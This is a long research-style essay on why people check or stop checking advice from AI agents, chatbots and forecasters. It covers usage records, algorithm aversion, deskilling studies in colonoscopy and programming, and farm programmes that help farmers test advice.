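Records could show experienced users checking less for several reasons. A user whose checks keep finding no errors may lower her estimate of the error rate and stop checking, as in the worked example, or she may get careless. Models also improve, so someone who checks less this year than last may be responding to more accurate advice. Careful users may also leave, which lowers the average amount of checking among those who remain.

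The last of these could produce all of the rise in automatic approval. Suppose 100 people start using a coding agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If those 20 all stay and 50 of the other 80 stop using it, the share of users who approve everything doubles from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), even though nobody has changed their habits.

The most experienced users in Anthropic's data must also have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average at least five a day. Someone who uses an agent that much may have wanted it to run by itself all along.

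Better models are also hard to rule out as an explanation, because Anthropic was releasing new ones while people gained experience. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, but they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each release, which suggests that new models were not the only reason for the increase. This is weaker evidence about approvals, because Anthropic broke those down by users' experience and not by model.

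| Study | What it measured | Period | Could better models explain a change? | Could careful users leaving explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Reliance | One session | No | Unlikely |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Confidence in the AI, missing steps restored | One session | No | Unlikely |
| Yazan and colleagues | Pages opened | One session | No | Unlikely |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Reported routines and confidence | About six months | Yes | Yes |
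| Anthropic's records | Approvals and interruptions | Up to five months | Yes | Yes |

The experiments can isolate learning because they kept the adviser the same and ended before many people could drop out. Jones and colleagues used random assignment, so their experiment is the best evidence that feedback changes reliance. But none of the experiments lasted long enough to test whether people check less after months of good answers. *Verification Without Distrust* and the other one-off surveys can't separate the explanations because they didn't measure change over time.

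Anthropic could use its existing records to compare people who joined in different months but were using the same model in the same week, which would remove the effect of better models. It could also follow only the people who stayed for the whole period, so that departures could not change the average. To find out whether those people had learned that the agent was reliable or had stopped paying attention, researchers would need to plant harmless errors and count how many the users caught.

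## Why is reliance hard to undo once it has formed?

A user who sees her adviser fail can start checking its answers more carefully, but she can also stop using it or carry on as before. The engineering students whose diagnostic aid failed early did keep checking, but they had to go on working with the aid. A farmer can ask someone else, or decide that one mistake doesn't matter.

A farmer who stops using an adviser can no longer over-rely on it. But she still has to decide when to sow and what to spray, and she may also follow her next adviser without checking its advice.

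### Leaving after a bad answer

In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. Volunteers in their experiments chose whether their bonus would depend on a model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

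Later experiments narrowed the claim. The same three researchers found in 2018 that people would use an imperfect model much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm, so the aversion seems to arise only after people see an error. In Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisers, the AI lost more followers after a poor record, but it had started with many more. The larger loss may therefore partly reflect that higher starting point rather than special harshness towards machines. All these experiments measured whether people relied on advice, not whether they checked it.

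Giving up an option is hard to reverse because people stop getting evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They offer it as an alternative explanation for behaviour that others attribute to a dislike of risk or change. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that people who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it avoid it and so don't learn that they were wrong.

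Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a farmer could instead ask a neighbour who is wrong 25% of the time. Like the user in the earlier example, the farmer starts by estimating the chatbot's error rate at 20%, as if she had already seen five answers and one was wrong. She learns at once whether each new answer is right, and she permanently stops using the chatbot if her estimate rises above 25%.

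- If the first answer is wrong, her estimate rises to 2/6, or 33%, and she leaves.
- If the first is right and the second is wrong, it rises to 2/7, or 29%, and she leaves.
- If the first two are right and the third is wrong, it rises to 2/8, or exactly 25%, and she stays.

After two answers, 19% of such users have stopped asking, and about 26% eventually will, even though the chatbot is much better than the neighbour. If the chatbot were wrong 40% of the time, every user who kept asking would eventually find out and leave. Mistaken distrust therefore lasts in this example, while mistaken trust corrects itself as long as the farmer sees every error. When errors stay hidden, as in much of the farm evidence, mistaken trust can last as long as mistaken distrust.

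Denrell extends the argument to people who use a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. They still learn about it, but from fewer results, so they correct a low opinion more slowly than a high one.

### When the forecast is wrong

Weather forecasts are a good test of these ideas because farmers later see the actual weather. Even a farmer who has stopped acting on forecasts can compare them with the rain, as long as she still hears them. That should weaken the hot stove effect.

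Trust in seasonal forecasts fell for a long time in southern Africa after a warning in 1997. A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to the region, led forecasters to warn of poor rains that year, but much of Zimbabwe then had a better season than people had expected. In *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*, Patt writes that the aftermath of this episode and a similar one in Brazil in the early 1990s suggested that one perceived error could lower trust for years.

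A seasonal forecast can seem wrong when it wasn't, because it gives probabilities. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of a dry season, 30% of a normal one and 20% of a wet one, and those figures are exactly right, the season will still be normal or wet half the time. A farmer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the forecaster has this much skill and a 50% chance that he has none, in which case he should have given each outcome a one-in-three chance. She should then lower her estimate of the chance that he is skilled to 47% after a normal season, or to 37.5% after a wet one, so one season doesn't justify years of distrust. But a farmer who heard only that a drought was coming had good reason to think she had been misinformed.

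Explaining the forecasts to farmers may help. *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) studied workshops in Zimbabwe. A university press release carried by NASA Earth Observatory reports yields 9.4% higher over two years, and 18.7% higher in a good year, than those of farmers who had not taken part. Farmers chose whether to use the forecasts, so some of that difference may reflect who chose to use them. The yields also don't show whether farmers who understand probabilities keep trusting forecasts after one is wrong.

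Better evidence on how farmers respond to wrong forecasts comes from India. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) ran experiments on rainfall forecasts up to 15 days ahead, some as paid tasks with farmers and others through a real voice-call service. Farmers wanted the forecasts, but after an error they trusted them less and used them less often. The drop was smaller when the first forecasts had been accurate. *ICARE Weather Project Karnataka*, by PxD, a non-profit that runs phone services for farmers, describes an experiment on the same question with coffee growers, which also tried brief lessons on what a probability means.

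These farmers responded to errors by partly withdrawing, a response that Denrell's extension covers. Early accuracy limited the damage from later errors among the farmers, who could stop listening, while an early error kept the students in the spacecraft experiment checking. It is an inference that both results carry over to chatbots, but if they do, an early mistake would leave a service with fewer users, and those who stayed would check more.

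A good forecast can change what farmers do. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, an insurance product or neither. According to J-PAL, 100 villages served as the comparison group and 50 got insurance, and the researchers recorded each farmer's own expectation in early May before delivering the forecast. The forecast changed farmers' beliefs and then their planting. This is evidence that farmers trusted and relied on the forecast before anyone could know whether it was right, so we can learn little from it about how they treat a forecaster who has just been wrong.

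### Thirty-eight million forecasts

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, two to four weeks ahead. PxD had sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers in a pilot the year before. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes the planned follow-up to the 2025 forecasts, which included phone surveys of about 26,000 farmers in three states and a randomised comparison in Odisha with a sample of 2,058 farmers. Farmers in 57 of Odisha's blocks got voice calls as well as texts, and those in 61 others got only texts.

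The surveys covered whether farmers remembered and understood the forecast, whether they used it, what they planted and how the crop did. None of the eight research questions was about whether farmers compared the forecast with another source or with the rain that came. The season would also have been a poor one for studying how farmers respond to a wrong forecast. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the forecasts were accurate and predicted an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance.

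The next year, a different forecast was visibly wrong. In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-assisted forecasts for 3,196 blocks, with new probabilities every Wednesday (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That same week the department predicted that the monsoon would reach the coast of Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. For a farmer without irrigation, a nine-day error can mean paying to sow again (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*).

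Many farmers have therefore had an accurate AI forecast one year and may have heard a wrong official one the next. Call records could show whether farmers who got the 2025 forecast kept listening longer than those who didn't. This would test, on a huge scale, whether early accuracy reduces the effect of later errors. But the records would not show whether the farmers who kept listening checked the forecasts or simply believed them.

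### Carrying on

People may also see an error without changing their minds, or without showing that they have. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, ten times each. On every trial a person saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned from the researchers whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The experiment measured trust and reliance, but nobody had to check the answers themselves.

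They compared the ratings with those of an ideal learner who starts with an estimate p₀ of the AI's accuracy, held with the weight of S earlier answers. After c correct and f wrong answers, the ideal estimate is

(S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

The user in the worked example applied this method to her clean checks. With S = 10 and a starting estimate of 70%, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7/11, or about 64%.

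On average, people's ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the ideal learner's (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match). Biswas and colleagues show that this was mostly because many ratings did not change at all, rather than because everyone learned slowly. Ratings stayed the same in 67.3% of trials, and when they did change, the slope was 0.949, close to ideal.

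They therefore split the analysis into two parts. The first, which they call the *gate*, predicts whether a rating changes at all, based on the gap between the person's current belief and what just happened. For someone who thinks the AI is 80% reliable, a correct answer is a gap of 0.2 and a wrong one is a gap of 0.8. They estimate that the wrong answer makes the odds of any change about 2.2 times as high. The second part predicts how much a rating changes, if it does. Among ratings that changed, a wrong answer left the rating about 19 points lower than a correct one would have.

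People may leave their ratings unchanged even when they are still open to new evidence. Suppose a person has seen eight answers and believes the AI is 80% reliable, with the same starting weight of ten. A ninth correct answer should raise her estimate by one point, but few people will move a 100-point slider by so little. Tiredness or rounding could also keep a rating flat, just as real inertia would. Selecting only the trials in which ratings changed pushes up the 0.949 figure, so it isn't clean evidence that people who change their ratings are ideal learners. Biswas and colleagues make both points.

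Rounding is a less convincing explanation for people whose rating never moved within any task. They had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs may have changed, but the ratings they reported were off from the AI's true accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

Deciding that an adviser is unreliable may not be enough to stop people from following it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students rated an always-wrong adviser as unreliable, but most still followed it on the last question. A user can keep following an adviser after it makes errors because she hasn't lowered her opinion of it, or because she has but doesn't act on that opinion. Telling her about more errors would help only in the first case.

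### Doctors after three months with AI

A user who decides to start checking again must still be able to do it. Many checks take skill, such as diagnosing a diseased leaf or finding a fault in a program, and people can lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others.

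In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The doctors had no AI answer to check on those days, so the study measured their unaided performance. This is relevant to checking because a doctor who misses growths when working alone is less able to notice when the software misses them.

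There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill:

- The patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI. Adjusting for age and sex left the drop in place, but other differences could remain.
- Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Busier doctors may have hurried.
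- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), and the doctors found slightly more cancers.
- Centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, as they would if those rates had been partly luck.

Skill loss alone also doesn't easily explain the results from the days with AI. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. That difference may be chance, but a change in the patients would explain both this fall and the one on days without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose skills built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which is a loss of effort more than of ability and might be quicker to reverse.

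*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, calls the Polish study of doctors "a contested first signal". It adds that an earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from this kind of software, which makes it less clear what the doctors had come to depend on. In a letter that shares the original article's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless unless the software fails or misleads them. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

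Japanese doctors did not show the same decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on a study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that detection without the software kept improving over three years. But doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate when the software was off as when it was on. The letter-writers suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths. If they are right, the danger is what doctors overlook while the software is running. However, the study was observational, so other differences between the examinations may explain the result.

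### Programmers who never learned to check

A user may also never acquire the skill needed to check AI advice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library for running several jobs at once that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding faults in code, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Programmers need these skills to check what an AI has written.

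The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, says the gap was widest on finding faults. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. So on average, they learned a good deal less and saved little or no time.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted people into six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked for explanations or worked at understanding the code, and average scores were 65% or higher. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to the assistant and averaged 39% or less. But the groups were tiny, with about 26 people split six ways, and people chose how to work, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The group without AI also happened to start with a small advantage,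 with six perfect scores on a preliminary quiz against three in the AI group. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, which is not how most people would try to learn a library they expected to need again.

Larger experiments find a smaller effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve a series of fraction problems and gave some participants a chatbot that already had the solutions. They removed the chatbot without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used it solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid being dropped by using the chatbot. When the researchers repeated the experiment with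 a test of ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

The second experiment had 585 people after exclusions. The table divides them by how they said they had used the chatbot.

| How people worked | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked the chatbot for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
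| Had it but said they did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The four groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people sorted themselves into them, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the harm. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers. Those who asked for answers had probably missed the practice the others got, or no longer felt like working a problem through, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The skipping matters here because checking advice also takes effort and is easy to give up. Applying the result to checking is an inference, since the chatbot was always right and there was no point in checking it.

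Two newer studies also suggest, but don't prove, that using AI can leave people less skilled on their own. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. Either study's result could also arise if people who struggle turn to AI more.

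*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which dependence can become irreversible. Its rates of forgetting, fitted to studies in four fields, differ by a factor of about 25, with pilots' skills fading slowly and exam knowledge fading fast. One of those studies is the Polish colonoscopy study, taken at face value, so the model shows what would follow from skill loss but adds no evidence that it happens. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) is more cautious. It acknowledges that experiments repeatedly find unchanged or lower unaided performance after AI help, but argues that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because the records covering millions of users show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

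### When her own checks stop paying

Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, and losing skill makes that less likely. A user who is out of practice takes longer over each check, which raises c, and misses more errors, which lowers d. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time (p) and a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 (L), checking is worthwhile only when 10 × d is greater than c.

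| | Cost of a check (c) | Chance it catches an error (d) | Average saving from a check | Cheaper course | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice | 5 | 90% | 9 | Check | 6 |
| Out of practice | 6 | 50% | 5 | Don't check | 10 |

Now that she is less able to check the advice, she is right to stop checking, even though the adviser has not improved. But she loses 4 more on each question than she used to, and without practice her checks will get even weaker. A warning that the adviser is wrong one time in ten would not change her decision, because she already took that error rate into account.

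Becoming reliant can be just as reasonable. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that handing over a task may be efficient each time, while doing so repeatedly wears the skill away. Checking keeps the next check easy and accurate, but the rule leaves out this benefit, which is too small to notice on any one occasion. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were in a different position, since someone who learns a library through an AI may start out in the second row of the table.

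Relearning would return her to the first row, and it is worthwhile if it costs less than 4 times the number of questions she still expects to ask. If she asks 25 questions a year, as Kenyan farmers ask their chatbot, relearning would save her 100 a year, the cost of one wrong answer. That might justify an afternoon with an extension agent, but hardly a course. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would recover a much larger outlay within weeks. Relearning should also be easier for people whose skill has only weakened, as the Polish doctors' may have, than learning would be for people who never had the skill.

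People can check some advice even when they lack the skill to judge it themselves. A programmer who can no longer read the code can still run it on data with known answers, although choosing revealing tests also takes some knowledge. The cotton farmers of Warangal had lost much of their ability to judge seed, but they could have split a field between two seeds and compared them if the labels had been reliable. A farmer like Wu can see that a test strip has died without knowing anything about herbicides.

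## Which farm programmes keep farmers testing advice?

A test strip takes no special skill, but a farmer has to think of it, leave ground for it and remember the result. Some farm programmes help by teaching farmers to run their own checks or giving them a tool, and others pool many farmers' results. Under the rule p × d × L > c, a programme can make checking worthwhile by making it easier (lowering c) or more likely to catch an error (raising d). Getting farmers to keep checking after the trainers leave is harder, and evaluators seldom looked at whether they did. They mostly measured what farmers used, bought or harvested.

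| Programme | What a farmer can check | When she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Field school | Whether pests justify spraying | The same morning |
| Comparison plot | Whether a seed or input does better on her land | Harvest |
| Leaf colour chart | Whether the crop needs nitrogen | Within minutes |
| Tricot trial | Which of three varieties does best | Harvest, or later for pooled results |
| Ratings | A seller's record with other farmers | Before she buys |
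| Scratch-off code | Whether a pack is what its label says | Within minutes |

### Farmer field schools

In a typical farmer field school, about 25 farmers meet every week for a season beside a shared field. They manage one plot in the usual local way and another by the school's methods, which often include integrated pest management (spraying only when pests do enough damage to justify it). Each week the farmers count the pests and the insects that eat them, draw what they found, and debate whether to spray. The trainer is supposed to ask questions and let the farmers work out the answers. A farmer who has learned this method can check a dealer's advice to spray against what she finds in her own field.

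*Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes*, a systematic review by Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2014), reports that at least ten million farmers in 90 countries have attended farmer field schools. The reviewers found 92 evaluations, none randomised, and judged only 15 sound enough to guide policy. In those 15, farmers who had attended got yields 13% higher than comparison farmers (95% confidence interval 4% to 22%). Profits were 19% higher, though that figure comes from only two studies. The yield figure may be too high, because small studies with poor yield results may have gone unpublished. For pesticide use, the review gives a fall of 23% in the text but 17% in a table, where the margin of error includes no change.

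Most of these gains come from pilot projects that evaluators visited soon after the training. In the few programmes that had expanded nationwide, surveys more than two years later found no sign of better farming results. These programmes were larger than the pilots and were followed for longer, so it isn't clear whether graduates had dropped what they learned or had never learned it properly. In *Farmer field schools*, a summary of the research, Waddington and White point to the difficulty of keeping skilled trainers once a pilot ends. Many trainers in the large programmes were extension staff used to giving instructions, and a farmer who is simply told to spray less doesn't learn how to test that advice.

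The difference between pilots and large programmes may help explain an old dispute about the effects of farmer field schools. *Farmer field schools*, a presentation by Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2013), quotes one researcher in 2004 who saw "remarkable, widespread and lasting developmental impacts" and another team the same year that found no significant effect on graduates or their neighbours.

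Field school lessons did not usually spread to graduates' neighbours. Yields on neighbours' farms were 2% higher than on comparison farms, which could easily be chance, and their pesticide use did not clearly change. But in Malawi, farmers took up composting and pit planting from their peers. A neighbour can see a compost heap and copy it, but can see little when a field school graduate counts insects and decides not to spray. Waddington and colleagues found that simple practices such as spraying less sometimes spread when better-educated farmers attended, though not for long. Even then, neighbours copied the decision to spray less without copying the insect counts behind it.

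The review covers knowledge, farming practices, yields and income, but not whether graduates kept inspecting their crops before deciding what to do. Less spraying is weak evidence that they did, because a farmer who sprays less might be counting insects or just following a new rule.

### What one small plot can show

A farmer cannot judge some advice by looking at the crop today. If a dealer recommends a new maize variety, for example, she can plant it beside her usual one, in two plots of the same size on similar soil. She sows both on the same day at the same spacing, gives them the same fertiliser and weeding, and weighs each harvest separately. Both plots get the same rain, so a drought lowers both yields and affects the difference between them much less. Comparing the two plots is therefore a better test than comparing this year's harvest with last year's.

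Chance still affects the result, because one plot may have richer soil or lose more plants to insects. Suppose these accidents give each plot's yield a standard deviation of 400 kg per hectare, about half the variation on the Ugandan fertiliser plots, which were spread over five research stations. The difference between the two plots then has a standard deviation of 400 × √2, or about 566 kg per hectare. If the new variety yields 300 kg per hectare more on average, it will produce the larger harvest in about 70% of seasons.

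The table compares that test with two others. The figures for urea use the response to nitrogen on the Ugandan plots.

| What the two plots compare | True difference (kg per hectare) | Chance the better plot wins in one season | Seasons needed for a 95% chance that it is ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength urea and no urea | 2,250 | Over 99.9% | 1 |
| Full-strength urea and urea with 32% nitrogen | 700 | 89% | 2 |
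| Two varieties of similar quality | 300 | 70% | 10 |

One season can therefore show whether fertiliser works at all, but it is a poor basis for choosing between similar seeds. Few cotton brands in Warangal would have stayed on sale for the ten seasons needed in the last row. The farmer also needs to record the yields, since the Indonesian seaweed farmers changed their methods only after researchers gave them a table of their own results.

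Agronomists use the same idea in *nutrient-omission plots*. One plot gets nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and three others each omit a different one. If the plot without potassium yields about as much as the full one, the soil is probably supplying enough potassium, and the farmer can question advice to buy more. Four plots take more land and work than two, and a small shortage is as hard to detect as a small difference between varieties. But soil usually changes more slowly than seed brands, so the result should stay useful for longer.

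### Pooling the results of many farms

Ten farmers can learn in one season what would take one farmer ten seasons, because chance differences between their farms mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average difference falls from 566 kg with one farm to 80 kg with 50, so a true difference of 300 kg stands out. Pooling results doesn't cancel out anything that affects every farm, so if the whole district has a drought, the 50 farms only show which variety does better in a drought. The best variety on average may also be wrong for a farmer with unusual soil.

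Tricot, short for "triadic comparisons of technologies", is a way to organise farmers' own trials. Van Etten's *First experiences with a novel farmer citizen science approach* describes pilot studies in India, East Africa and Central America. Organisers divide a pool of varieties into different sets of three and give each farmer one set, in packets labelled only A, B and C. She grows all three on small plots, then reports which did best and worst. Because the names are hidden, she can't favour a variety just because others are planting it, as farmers in Warangal often did with Gemini cotton.

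Farmers rank the varieties because that is easier to do reliably than describing each one. Collecting such descriptions takes training and usually leads to errors, van Etten told Seed World, a trade magazine. Rankings lose some information, but using many farms makes up for it. In the example above, the better of the two varieties would rank first on about 70% of farms. In a trial with 50 farms, it would have a more than 99% chance of ranking first on most of them.

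To combine rankings of three, statisticians can use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each variety a score. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, the model works like this:

- A ranks first with probability 3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 1), or 50%.
- If A is first, B beats C with probability 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%.
- All three come out in the right order with probability 50% × 67%, or 33%.

Two farmers in three would therefore put at least one variety in the wrong place. Software finds the variety scores that make all the farmers' rankings together most likely. Because the farmers' sets of varieties overlap, it can also compare varieties that no farmer grew side by side.

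Tricot plots are as small as possible so that farmers with little land can join, but large enough to limit competition between neighbouring varieties, according to *The tricot citizen science approach applied to on-farm variety evaluation*. *The tricot approach*, a retrospective, says earlier farmer-run trials struggled with unreliable data and with expanding to many farms, and presents tricot as a solution. The method's main purpose is to help plant breeders match varieties to the places and people that will use them, so for breeders a trial can succeed even if no farmer compares varieties again. Farmers who take part practise running a comparison, but they still need an organiser to pool the results.

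### Reading a leaf

A leaf colour chart is a plastic strip with four panels, from yellowish green to dark green. The farmer holds it against a leaf of her crop. A dark leaf usually means the plant has enough nitrogen, and a pale one means it needs urea. She can repeat the check several times a season and, unlike with a harvest, she learns the result while she can still change how much urea she applies. If a chatbot tells her to apply more, she can test that advice against her own plants before she buys any.

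In *Leaf Color Chart for Managing Nitrogen Fertilizer in Lowland Rice in Bangladesh*, Alam, Ladha and colleagues (2005) reported an early field test with between 8 and 36 farmers whose fields had plenty of water. They found that using the chart raised yields and profits in all six seasons, compared with farmers' usual practice. Islam and Beg (2021), in *Rule-of-Thumb Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, later ran a randomised trial in Bangladesh, where subsidies had encouraged farmers to use too much urea. Farmers who received a chart and basic instructions used 8% less urea without losing yield.

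That is good evidence that the chart helped farmers decide, but urea use is not a direct measure of checking. Some farmers may have read the chart before every application, while others may have learned from the training to use less urea. The chart can also be misleading, because other problems, such as a shortage of sulphur, can turn leaves pale. The farmer also has to trust whoever decided which shade means "add urea", so she is checking one adviser's recommendation against another's rule.

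*Assessing the impact of leaf colour charts among cotton farmers*, from Precision Development (PxD), describes a 2024 trial with 1,253 growers in 60 villages in Maharashtra, India. One group got a chart, training and phone advice. Three other groups got the same support plus small financial incentives, which differed by group, and a fifth group got none of these. The trial can show whether money encourages farmers to use the chart, but researchers would have to return after the payments stop to find out whether the money creates a habit.

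### Rating vets and shops

Farmers can also pool what they know about the people who sell to them. In Sahiwal district in Pakistan, farmers pay veterinary workers to artificially inseminate their cows and buffalo. They can't judge the semen or the worker's technique, and even a good insemination often fails. Before the trial reported in *No bulls* (Hasanain, Khan and Rezaee, 2023), about 70% of inseminations succeeded, although the district's training and equipment made 85% to 90% possible. Farmers' estimates of their own worker's success rate were unrelated to the actual rate. A typical farm in the records had five or six animals, each needing insemination about once a year, so a farmer would take about four years to see 25 results.

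Hasanain and colleagues set up a call centre to pool these results. Government workers recorded each visit on a smartphone. The call centre rang the farmer the next day to ask the price, and 60 days later to ask whether the animal was pregnant. After nine months, it began telling about half of the farmers, chosen at random, the success rates and average prices of the best workers near them. By then, almost every worker had more than 25 results each for cows and buffalo.

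Inseminations succeeded about 85% of the time for farmers who got this information, 17 percentage points more than for control farmers. The estimate is based on only 143 inseminations and is significant only at the 10% level. More than half of the farmers used a private provider afterwards, and the information made no difference to their results. The gain was among those who went back to a government worker. They were no more likely to switch to a different government worker than similar farmers without the information, so the workers probably took more care. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result because farmers chose which provider to use. The information also improved calibration, which few farm studies measure. Farmers who got it came to hold beliefs about their workers that closely matched the records, while control farmers' beliefs still did not match.

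The researchers did the final survey just before they shut the system down, so it can't show what happened afterwards. A farmer only had to answer the phone, and the call centre made the comparisons. Without the call centre, she would again have had only her own few animals to judge by.

Miehe, Sparrow and colleagues (2023), in *The (Perceived) Quality of Agricultural Technology and Its Adoption*, tried a similar system with 348 seed dealers and about 3,500 maize farmers across 130 areas of eastern Uganda. In a random half of the areas, farmers rated local dealers' seed from one to five stars on qualities such as germination and yield. The researchers sent the average scores to farmers by text, repeated them in person, and gave each dealer a certificate to display. Farmers in the other areas heard only the dealers' names.

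Dealers whom farmers rated got more customers, and after two seasons farmers in those areas had higher yields. *What changed when Ugandan farmers rated input quality and local vendor services*, by Van Campenhout, Miehe and Spielman, reports that the share of farmers using improved seed rose by 4 percentage points from a base of 58%. A one-day course on storing seed made no clear difference by itself, but it seemed to help dealers who were also being rated, because the ratings gave them a reason to use what they had learned.

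These ratings are weaker evidence than the Pakistani ones because they are based on farmers' opinions rather than on whether a pregnancy occurred. If every farmer in an area blames the seed for drought damage, averaging their scores will not correct the mistake. The texts also described seed generously, as "okay", "good", "very good" or "excellent", and a shop with four stars out of five counted as excellent. Miehe and colleagues think the ratings worked partly by restoring trust in the seed market, so some of the increase in buying may reflect reassurance more than better information about dealers.

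### Codes on the packet

Uganda has also tried scratch-off labels. A farmer who buys a labelled bottle of weedkiller or bag of seed scratches off a panel, texts the code underneath, and gets a reply confirming what the product is. *An Evaluation of the Impact of E-verification on Counterfeit Agricultural Inputs* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and Thai, 2019) tested the scheme in 240 villages, grouped in pairs that shared a market. One village in each pair got recorded phone messages and public demonstrations, and half of those villages also got discount vouchers.

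Gilligan and colleagues conclude that very few farmers used the codes. In the main season of 2017, 12% of households in the promoted villages tried to check a weedkiller, and 1.5% tried to check maize seed. But most households had bought nothing with a label. About 20% had bought labelled weedkiller, so roughly three in five of those buyers tried the code. In villages with vouchers, the share was nearer three in four, but project staff there often helped farmers scratch the label when they claimed their discount. The survey took place around the end of that season, so it can't show how many farmers would have kept checking without the messages, meetings and vouchers.

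The promotion also increased trust and reliance. It made farmers less likely to think that half or more of the labelled seed or weedkiller was fake. About 13.5% of households in the promoted villages planted hybrid maize, compared with 10.5% in the other villages, but yields and farm income did not measurably improve. More farmers also used fertiliser, although no fertiliser carried a label.

The code confirms only that a product is what its label claims, because nobody in the scheme tested the contents. It also cannot show whether the product suits the crop. If Wu's fomesafen had carried a code, he could have confirmed that the weedkiller was genuine, but it would still have killed his sesame.

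### Who can afford to test?

Testing takes land and labour, and small farmers get less in return. Suppose two farmers, one with half a hectare and the other with five, each try a new variety on a tenth of a hectare. If the variety fails completely, the first loses a fifth of her harvest and the second loses a fiftieth. If it yields 300 kg more per hectare, the first will gain 150 kg a season by planting it everywhere, and the second will gain 1,500 kg. The trial takes about the same land and labour on both farms, so a poor farmer may be right to skip a test that would be worthwhile for her richer neighbour.

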